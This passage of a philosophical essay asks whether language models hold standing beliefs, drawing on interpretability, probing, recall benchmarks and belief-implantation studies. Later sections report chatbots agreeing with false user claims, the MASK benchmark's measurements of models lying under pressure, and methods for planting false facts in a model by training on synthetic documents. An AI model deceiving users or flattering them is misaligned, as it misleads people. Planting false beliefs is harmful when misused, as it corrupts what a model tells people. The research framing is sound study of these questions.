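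To tell whether a model stores a fact, we need a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers divides the main theories into two kinds. In the first, a state represents something if it carries information about it, as certain cells in the visual system respond to edges. In the second, a state represents something because of how the system uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein apply several such theories to language models and argue that the models have internal representations.

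Both ideas give some support to the view that the fact is represented in the weights. If two copies of a model learned different capitals for Texas, the difference in their training texts caused a difference in their weights, which leads them to give different answers. But that difference may be spread across millions of weights, each of which also affects other outputs.

Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger", a system that lists an AI's attitudes as they arise. While the AI plays chess, the log might record that it has the goal of winning and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will win. A log of dispositional beliefs would be much harder to produce. It would never end if a model that believes p also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests listing only the most significant attitudes or searching for those that meet some criterion. But if the logger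 searched by asking the model questions, the questions might create beliefs the model didn't already have.

### Where is the Eiffel Tower?

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model called GPT-J represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's processing and then repairs it piece by piece. As Chalmers describes it, the method has three steps:

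1. The researchers give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and they save its activations.
2. They run the same prompt again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" at the input. The model no longer says "Paris".
3. They repeat the corrupted run many times. Each time, they restore the saved activations at one place and check how far this brings "Paris" back.

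Restoring the last token's activations in the final layer has the largest effect, as expected, since the output comes directly from there. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer usually has the next largest effect, which suggests that this layer is important for recalling where the tower is.

So far the method has dealt only with activations. Researchers then changed the weights of the middle layer so that the model would answer "Rome" instead of "Paris", and the altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is better evidence about the model's state before anyone asks the question. If researchers make the change on Monday and nobody uses the model until Tuesday, the model will place the tower in Rome the first time someone asks, because the change was in the weights overnight. A dispositionalist can accept this, since changing what a glass is made of also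 changes whether it is fragile.

The experiments don't show that the researchers found a single representation of the tower's location. When other researchers gave an altered model the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seems to track words more than concepts, since models handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that causal tracing does not appear to reveal a robust representation of the fact.

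People have one-way memories too. Someone may know that "hibou" means "owl" but be unable to recall the French word for "owl". A representationalist can say that the person has stored one fact and can retrieve it only from the French word. The model may instead fail because the researchers altered one route to the answer and left others unchanged. Such failures may therefore reflect the alteration more than how a model stores what it learned in training.

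In 2024, Anthropic researchers got a more detailed picture of a model's activations by using a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that translates them into a much longer list of units, very few of which are active at once. Their largest auto-encoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own units. But these units correspond to concepts, and having a concept of a borough isn't the same as believing something about it. We would still need to know whether the model takes the borough to be north or south of the Thames.

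Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to decoding whole propositions. They used probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to work out which name the model had connected with which country. They could then recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But this was in the prompt, so the result concerns information from the context.

Zahedi and colleagues' study of Gemma suggests another reason it is hard to locate a fact in a model. Gemma reached Texas and then Austin at different tokens and layers. If a model assembles its answers this way, there may be no single place that holds the fact an answer expresses, although the weights as a whole determine what the model will say.

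### What can a probe find?

Researchers who want to know whether a model treats a statement as true often train a probe. They collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", run each one through the model, and save the activations at a chosen layer with the label "true" or "false". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training sets the coefficients and the constant using the labeled examples. The probe receives only the activations, so if it can classify new statements correctly, the activations contain some information that correlates with truth, at least for those statements.

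Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing a model to scanning the brain of someone who is considering a claim, to infer from the scan alone whether they believe it. The person in the scanner is already thinking about the claim. Likewise, a probe needs activations, which exist only once the model has a prompt, and in these experiments the prompt is usually the statement itself. A probe can therefore detect a state before the model answers, but not before it receives the prompt.

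Suppose a probe classifies "112 is not divisible by 3" as something the model takes to be true. The probe would give the same result whether the model had memorised this in training or added the digits while reading. Because reading doesn't change the weights, the model was already disposed to represent the statement as true, but that disposition could still be like Tom's. The evidence would be stronger if a probe found that the model was representing Austin as the capital of Texas while planning a protest outside the governor's office, before anyone had mentioned the capital. Even then, the request might have prompted the model to work the fact out.

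Probes sometimes disagree with what models say. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, note that the probes had tended to be more accurate, which led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". They asked whether the disagreement could have other causes. For example, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use, just as a doctor can recognize a fever from a patient's flushed face even if the patient is unaware of it.

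### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria that a representation should meet to be treated as a belief, and it can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy comes first. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and true beliefs would help explain that, so the representation should be right about most of the things the model ought to know. But in any set of statements whose truth researchers can be sure of, the true ones also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe may learn to detect one of these properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance, when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".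 This happened even though they had also trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If a model represents the cup as being to the right of the dog, it should also represent the dog as being to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't represent it as both even and odd. Coherence can't identify beliefs by itself, though, because a probe that detected what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories might also do well on this test.

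The third criterion, uniformity, is that the same method of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. We can think of a list of 2,560 activations as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. A linear probe looks for a direction in this space that separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found cases where this direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein took this as weak evidence against uniformity. They also admit that the requirement partly benefits researchers, who would struggle to find beliefs that took a different form for each subject. A model might still have beliefs of this kind.

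The last criterion is that the model must use the representation when it produces text, in a way that makes sense for a belief. Researchers can test this by asking a model whether Paris is in France, altering the activations that seem to mark the statement as true, and checking whether "False" becomes more likely. A similar experiment with the board game Othello produced persuasive evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black piece on one square to those for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. General beliefs are harder to test than a board position because what a model writes also depends on its goals.

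None of these criteria concerns time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one moment should relate to its beliefs at another, whether during training or a conversation. A representation could meet all four criteria when the model reads a statement, and we still wouldn't know whether the model had believed the statement a minute earlier.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria together. They trained linear probes on the list of numbers that the layers update for each token, and on the activations of single attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In large models, the probes were very sensitive to truth. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent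 across subjects, so the earlier doubts about uniformity may partly reflect narrow training data. Coherence was only moderate. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging.

The effect on behaviour is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because it makes it less likely that the probes merely found information the models didn't use. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it plays a belief's basic causal role. Moderate coherence needn't rule this out, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. But Mendozza and Søgaard examined activations, which are candidates for occurrent beliefs. Activations support a standing belief only indirectly, by showing what kind of state the weights are disposed to produce.

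### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that a representation that meets all four criteria must be a belief. It might be an acceptance, their term, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, for treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A hiker gathering mushrooms for dinner may accept that an unfamiliar one is poisonous and leave it alone, but say it's probably harmless if a friend asks about it in a quiz. Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other assumptions and can concern any subject. It differs from a belief because it depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief should stay the same across situations unless the evidence changes.

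Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too crude to make this distinction. They also point out that a probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for. In the work on Othello, the results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A model might also have beliefs in separate fragments, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say Geraldine does. A probe trained in one kind of situation could then miss what the model believes in another.

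Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to first study a model's behaviour in many contexts, varying the prompts, earlier conversation and available tools, and only then look for the mechanisms behind it. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody could discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather, but once we have seen birds flap their wings, we can ask what feathers contribute.

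They are right that a probe's result in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but it doesn't follow that behaviour should always come first. A model's answer to 25 × 16 may not show whether it remembered the product, like Ruth, or worked it out, like Tom. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Researchers could ask a model about a mushroom in a quiz, then ask again on behalf of someone about to eat it, keeping the evidence about the mushroom the same and using a probe both times. If the model's advice became more cautious while the probe's reading stayed the same, that would suggest a steady belief and a sensible response to the risk. If the reading changed as well, the probe might have found something closer to what the hiker accepts when she chooses her dinner.

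## How easily must the fact come out, and under which prompts?

Behaviour is good evidence of what a model believes only if researchers ask the right questions, and different questions about the same fact can get different answers. A model might correctly complete an encyclopedia paragraph with the name Bobby Paterson, but give the wrong name when a user asks who played bass in the Scottish band Love and Money. We have to decide how easily a fact must come out before we can say the model believed it.

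Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail in this way. They selected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in the training text of any large model, and put ten questions about each fact to 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times, because the same prompt can get different answers. Another model marked the responses, and each question q received a grade:

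g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Responses that are only partly right or that don't answer the question don't count. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

To test whether a fact was in the weights at all, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to continue the passage or answer a question at the end of it, without thinking first. A model that passes either task *encodes* the fact, meaning that g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt that resembles the training text.

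The researchers then took the passage away and asked four short questions. Two asked for the bassist who formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again, once in formal and once in conversational wording. The other two were reverse questions, which gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. A model *knows* the fact, in the researchers' sense, only if g(q) > 0.5 for all four. They tested this with and without thinking, which gave five possible profiles for each fact:

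1. Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it, even with thinking.
2. Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
3. Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
4. Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
5. Inference without encoding: the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps because it worked the answer out or made an educated guess.

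The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
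| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The strongest models tested encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26–34% of the facts despite encoding them, and with thinking they still fail to recall 11–12%. The newer GPT-5.2 encodes fewer of the facts (92.1%) than GPT-5 does (95.3%). Figures for stronger models released since then may differ.

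Rare facts are harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalls 84.6% of the popular facts it encodes, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

Encoding is good evidence that the weights contain some information, but weak evidence of belief. A choir singer who has memorized a Latin mass can supply the next word after hearing the previous line without knowing what the words mean. Testing a model with thinking turned off doesn't completely rule out inference, because Gemma combined two facts to get from Dallas to Austin before it wrote a word.

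### How many prompts must succeed?

Suppose a model's training text says that the Skarvik lighthouse is the work of the engineer Ida Brekke (both invented). Researchers ask four questions, eight times each:

1. "Which engineer designed the Skarvik lighthouse?" All eight responses are correct, so the grade is 1.
2. "Who came up with the lighthouse at Skarvik?" Seven are correct and one is incorrect, so the grade is 0.88.
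3. "Which lighthouse did the engineer Ida Brekke design?" Three are correct and five are incorrect, so the grade is 0.38.
4. "What's that lighthouse Ida Brekke did?" Two are correct, four are incorrect and two don't answer. The grade is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33.

The model passes two of the four prompts. It therefore believes that Brekke designed the lighthouse if belief requires success on at least one prompt, but not if belief requires success on most of them. Two more correct responses to the third prompt would raise the model's grade on that prompt to 0.63. The model would then pass three of the four, which is enough for a test that requires success on most prompts but not for one that requires success on all of them.

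We can't find out which of these standards is right for belief by collecting more data, because they are different views about what a believer has to be able to do. Requiring success on at least one prompt is too weak. Almost any model will say that Houston is the capital of Texas under some prompt, so it would count as believing both that Houston is the capital and that Austin is. Requiring success on every prompt is too strict, since a person who has believed something for years can still answer a confusing question about it wrongly. Requiring success on most prompts makes the result depend on how we count them. If the researchers added a hundred rewordings of the first question, the model would pass most of the test without having changed.

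Whether an object is fragile depends on how it behaves under the knocks it ordinarily gets. A granite block isn't fragile just because a big enough hammer would break it, and a wine glass is still fragile if it once survived a fall onto a carpet. Similarly, the prompts where someone would ordinarily need the fact should count most towards belief, so we should give little weight to a success that depends on a carefully built prompt or to a failure on a bizarre one. This doesn't give us an exact threshold, and what is ordinary for a tourist's chatbot may not be ordinary for a historian's.

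Recall with thinking resembles Lucy's slow recall of the address, and some recall failures are closer to the case of the psychotherapist. But "recall failure" also covers much milder cases, because a model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions. The larger models fail only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues count as not known without thinking. Suppose a model readily tells tourists who designed the lighthouse but can't name the lighthouse when given the engineer. It would be harsh to deny, for that reason, that it believes the engineer designed the lighthouse.

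### The reversal curse

Whether a model states a fact can depend on the direction of the question. In 2024, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A, which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there. A common explanation was that the model had learned the connection in only one direction.

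The effect persists in stronger models. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes when the questions are direct and 74% when they are reversed. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since a model that picked at random would get at least five of eight responses right less than 3% of the time. They conclude that the models have the two-way connection and only fail to recall it.

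The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this. A model that sees "Oasis" among the options could check it in the direction it learned, from the band to the club, even if it has no connection from the club to the band. Similarly, someone who can't recall the French word for "owl" may still pick "hibou" from a list.

Which explanation is right may not matter for belief, however, because both questions are about the same proposition. A dispositionalist would still count the failure against the model to some extent, because a model that can't recall the band when asked about the club might leave Oasis out of a history of the club.

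### Why does thinking help?

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, such as where a band first played. The reason is less obvious than it is for sums, since there is nothing to work out. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but can't recall without it. It also shrinks the gap between GPT-5's results on direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

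To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They let each model attempt a question up to 100 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would be correct. Thinking raised this chance whether k was small or large, and on one set of questions it nearly doubled the figure for Qwen3-32B at large k. So thinking leads to correct answers that the model would hardly ever give otherwise, as well as making likely answers likelier. Complex questions didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that thinking didn't help mainly by breaking problems into steps.

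Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, because every token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less. Beyond some length, more filler lowered accuracy, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

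The rest of the benefit comes largely from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. When they gave the model this list with thinking switched off, it did much better than with meaningless text of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking. They compare this to how thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

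This way of recalling facts is risky because the model may get the related facts wrong. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller difference.

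The thinking that best helps a model recall facts need not look like good reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on a separate set of trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its thinking didn't look consistently better. Often the model just reached the correct answer sooner. Before this training, telling the model to "think step-by-step" raised its score by about one percentage point, although it already thought before answering.

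### Does thinking retrieve an old belief or form a new one?

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it gave the wrong year, 2019, but with a long run of "Let me think." it gave the right one, 2018. The filler contains no information about Pennington, and the year would be hard to deduce from other facts, so the model very probably retrieved it from its weights.

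Another example is less clear. With thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied the facts from its thinking, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. They think the related facts helped it recall the answer, but it may have just continued the list. If so, it had at most a standing belief about the order of the kings, and it formed its belief about the tenth when asked, as Tom did with 25 × 16.

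Thinking can therefore do either, so we have to look at each case. Calderon and colleagues found that the models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently with thinking than without it. If thinking mostly helped these models make new guesses, we would expect their answers to vary more. The Gemma 3 models, when prompted to reason step by step, were more likely to get at least one of eight responses right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. For Gemma, more of the benefit may come from trying more answers.

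A fact that a model has to think to retrieve may still have been available enough beforehand to count as a belief, since Inga also thought for a moment before she recalled the address. If a model normally thinks before it answers, thinking is part of how it ordinarily uses its information, and a fact that it reliably reaches this way is a good candidate for a standing belief. We have less reason to say that it already believed a fact that comes out only after a user finds a special instruction or a developer trains the model further. We have even less reason if the answer depends on which related facts the model happens to write down first.

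### Which prompts are fair?

A fair prompt gives a model that has the fact a chance to use it. It doesn't supply the answer to a model that lacks the fact, or give either model a reason to say something else.

A prompt that contains the answer fails this test, even if the answer is easy to overlook. If a user writes "We're flying to Austin to see the governor" and later asks for the capital of Texas, the model can take the answer from the context. Calderon and colleagues didn't attach the Wikipedia passage to their reverse questions, because the passage often named the answer. Multiple-choice questions always contain the answer, so they test recognition better than recall.

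Leading prompts are also unfair, because they can get a model to agree with a false statement. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked five chatbots to produce true and false statements about a film or book, and then had each one check the statements. A user then presented the false statements as true. According to Republic World's *New Study Finds Claude Pushes Back, Gemini and DeepSeek Cave In* (2026), Claude resisted most consistently, while Gemini and DeepSeek often agreed and elaborated on scenes that never existed. Persistent nudging increased false agreement by nearly 29%.

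Ashique KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers, told WXXI News for *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) that a model may go along with a lie it "actually knew" was one, perhaps to please the user. This is plausible, especially when the model has just rejected the same statement. But a user's assertion is also evidence, and a model that is unsure about a minor scene might reasonably defer to someone who has apparently just watched the film. The model could therefore agree without changing its belief, or because its belief has changed. Asking again in a fresh conversation would show whether the model can still produce the original answer from its weights, but not what it believed when it agreed.

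One way to avoid leading a model is to leave the proposition out of the prompt. *Pander Score* (2026) uses two other models to write 32 realistic prompts for each proposition, and the model under test sees only these prompts. Each prompt must be one that models with credences of 25% and 75% in the proposition would answer noticeably differently. To test whether a model believes that vaccines don't cause autism, for example, a prompt might ask for help planning a baby's first medical appointments. A cautious answer could have causes other than a low credence, which is one reason to use many different prompts.

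### What the model says when nothing is at stake

Pressure can also hide a belief. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to detect this, with 1,500 situations in which a model has some reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The benchmark works as follows:

1. The model responds to the prompt that puts it under pressure.
2. It answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For facts with a yes-or-no answer, it also answers two indirect questions.
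3. Another model works out which version of the fact each response commits it to.
4. If the neutral answers disagree or express no view, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. If they agree with one another but conflict with the response under pressure, the model counts as having lied.

The researchers avoided phrases like "new evidence suggests" in their prompts, since these could change what the model believed instead of tempting it to hide its belief. Among ten leading models, the share of situations in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from early 2025 or before. Larger models answered neutral prompts consistently more often, so they more often had a belief by this standard, but they weren't more honest.

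Answers to neutral questions are better evidence of belief than answers given under pressure, because pressure gives us another explanation of what the model said. A request for a misleading press statement can explain a false figure, much as stinginess explains Joe's silence about his beer. A neutral question provides no such obvious alternative, so belief becomes a better explanation. But a question that looks neutral may not be, because a model's training may lead it to avoid a true answer whoever asks, much as the Muscovite in 1937 would.

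As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses had been truthful. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classified as clearly honest or lying. This supports the benchmark's classifications, but the check is not fully independent because it also relies on the model's answers without pressure.

MASK also assumes something like a standing belief, one that lasts from one conversation to the next. The neutral questions come in separate prompts, so the answers can show what the model believed under pressure only if it had the same belief both times. Since the two conversations share no context, the weights are the obvious place for that belief. Someone who rejects standing beliefs can still compare the neutral and pressured answers. Anthropic, which has used MASK's scenarios to collect examples of dishonest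 answers, points out that something has gone wrong when a model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure and doubles down, "regardless of whether we call it 'lying' or 'inconsistency.'"

### Can we tell how confident the model is?

Researchers also try to infer a model's degree of confidence from its answers. The usual methods are to ask the model how confident it is, count how often it gives the same answer, or look at the probability of a word such as "Yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but doubt that these methods measure them.

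A single report of confidence is partly a matter of chance, because software samples it from several that the model might have given. Repeating the question reduces this problem but introduces another, since the results depend on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible token a score x, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token k) = e^(x_k / T) / (the sum of e^(x_i / T) over all tokens i)

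Suppose a model has to say who directed the film *Fight Club*. It gives "Fincher" a score of 2 and "Tarantino" a score of 0, and no other answer has a realistic chance. The probability of "Fincher" is then 88% at a sampling temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. The model's weights are the same in each case, so these probabilities can't all be its confidence that Fincher directed the film.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens, including unlikely ones. Even with these settings, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. Temperature can also affect whether a model meets a simple pass mark. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and several wrong answers are each less likely, the model would usually fail Calderon and colleagues' test at their temperature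 of 1, but would pass almost every time at a temperature near 0.

Using the probabilities directly doesn't solve the problem, because the model assigns them to words rather than propositions, as with Gemma's 92% for "Austin". Suppose that, asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, other words for yes 15%, words for no 15%, "probably" 7%, and irrelevant words 3%. If we count only "Yes", the model's credence is 0.60. If we add the other words for yes, it is 0.75. If we then exclude everything except yes and no answers, it is 0.75 / 0.90, or 0.83. None of these calculations accounts for "probably", which expresses a view about the film but isn't a yes or a no. The probabilities can also change if we instead ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the proposition is the same.

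The effect of such changes depends on what we measure. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models passed the formal and conversational versions of their questions, in any of 104 comparisons. This suggests that the wording has little effect on overall scores, although a model could pass the same number of questions in each version while getting different facts right. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured stated probabilities instead. When models were told that their estimates would be scored by mean squared error, the estimates typically moved by about 12 percentage points. Much of this may be noise, because estimates varied by about 10 points even when the prompt stayed the same.

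These doubts are a bigger problem for assigning the model an exact credence than for saying it has a belief. Five correct responses out of eight don't mean that the model is 63% sure who designed the lighthouse. But if it names Ida Brekke under many fair prompts, at any reasonable temperature, we have good evidence that it has a settled answer, even if we can't say how confident it is.

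## Does the fact guide anything besides the answer?

An owner could teach a parrot to say "53rd Street" whenever anyone asked where the museum was. With enough practice, the parrot might answer strangers correctly however they worded the question, and so pass a test made up entirely of fair questions. But the phrase wouldn't guide anything else the parrot did. Inga's belief sends her to 53rd Street, and it would also make her get off the bus at the right stop and suggest a nearby café to a friend joining her.

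A chatbot can't walk to a museum, so we mostly have to judge whether it uses a fact by what else it writes. We could ask it to plan a day in New York, without asking for the museum's address, and see whether the route makes sense for a museum on 53rd Street. The model would have to supply the address itself. A direct question about the address might create the belief it was meant to detect, as the question about the blue bird may have done for Audi.

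True facts are hard to study this way because a model may have guessed them or worked them out. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by planting a false claim. A model can't work out from ordinary recipes that cakes should bake at 450°F, and the researchers know when they planted the claim.

### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They wanted to measure belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The facts fell into four groups:

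1. Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Nothing the model has read contradicts these.
2. Earlier events that the training data contradicts, such as Kansas voters removing abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022.
3. Technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
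4. Claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The claim about cakes is in this group too.

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In the world of the cake example, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C), use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter.

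The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact. In the first, they prompted the model with the most effective of 20 instructions Claude had written to convince it of the fact. In the second, they used causal tracing to choose a layer and edited its weights to link cakes with 450°F. In the third, they trained Llama on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that an AI model had written as if the fact were true.

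Only editing and training put the fact in the model's weights, where it could be a standing belief. The prompted model is still a useful comparison because it shows how a model behaves with the fact only in its context.

### Baking at 450°F

The first tests never asked for the oven temperature. In one, the model wrote software for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. In another, it answered questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would call for different precautions. In a third, it roughly estimated what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which should be higher if their ovens run hotter. Another AI model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear ones.

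Models generally used the planted facts in these tasks if they had received them through prompts or training documents, although they did so less in the practical tasks when the fact was very implausible. Editing the model directly mostly failed. One planted fact was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether finance students should take more psychology courses, the trained model said yes and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect. The edited model listed the advantages of both options and didn't mention the discovery.

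Slocum and colleagues also came close to making a model that could repeat a fact but not use it. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents. These models answered direct questions about as well as the models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to use the fact for something else. The variety seems to have connected the fact with more of what the model had already learned. Models trained only on English documents also gave the planted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

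A model can also bring up a fact too often. After training on documents about a successful trial of the drug Relyvrio, one model mentioned it when a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street, but she doesn't bring that up when someone asks her for career advice. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this problem. Putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document also helped, so that the model learned the fact without learning to mention it everywhere.

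### Does the fact survive an argument?

The researchers then challenged the planted facts. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the mistake in a passage that assumed the planted fact. They also had another AI model argue with it over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Kansas voters rejected the constitutional amendment, with 59% against, but the planted story was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false training, the prompted and edited models both correctly said that voters had rejected it, while the trained model repeated the planted result. In the debate, the trained model explained away the objections by citing high turnout in rural counties, while the prompted model eventually said that its story was inconsistent.

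The prompt seems to have only masked the model's belief, since the model returned to the true result as soon as it had a reason to doubt the prompt. Training on documents had a more lasting effect for most facts, but not for some of the least plausible. Later, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than plain prompting, but the models still gave up those beliefs more easily in an argument than beliefs planted by documents.

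Slocum and colleagues planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was. Even when it thought for longer, using about 1,200 tokens, it held on to the false facts about as often as before. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but decided on 450°F. It switched between the false and true claims partway through its thinking in at most 10% of cases.

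This stubbornness is only partly a good sign, because a believer should give up a claim when the evidence against it is strong enough. When the researchers gave the model a web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts, it abandoned the planted facts much more often. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model, which had never learned the false facts, about as easily. So the trained model does respond to evidence, but perhaps only because models tend to accept whatever appears in an authoritative source in their context.

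### Two laws of gravity

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two objects falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. Slocum and colleagues used training to plant a false inverse cube law in a model, under which the force would fall to an eighth. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the inverse cube law, it could correctly say that the law was wrong.

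The model's mistake spread to its conclusions about planets, so it seems to be more than a habit of writing the wrong formula while still believing Newton's law. In January, many people write last year's date on a form out of habit, although they know what year it is. That slip usually affects only the date, and they don't go on to work out their age from the wrong year.

The opposite explanation, that the model simply believes the inverse cube law, doesn't fit its criticism of the text. The model may be better described as in between believing the law and not believing it, as Schwitzgebel says of Geraldine and her son. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it believed the law before anyone gave it a task. We could learn more by asking it to criticise the text and then giving it a physics problem in the same conversation. Someone with a bad habit would probably take more care after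 noticing the mistake. If the model went straight back to the inverse cube law, the two laws would seem to guide separate parts of its behaviour.

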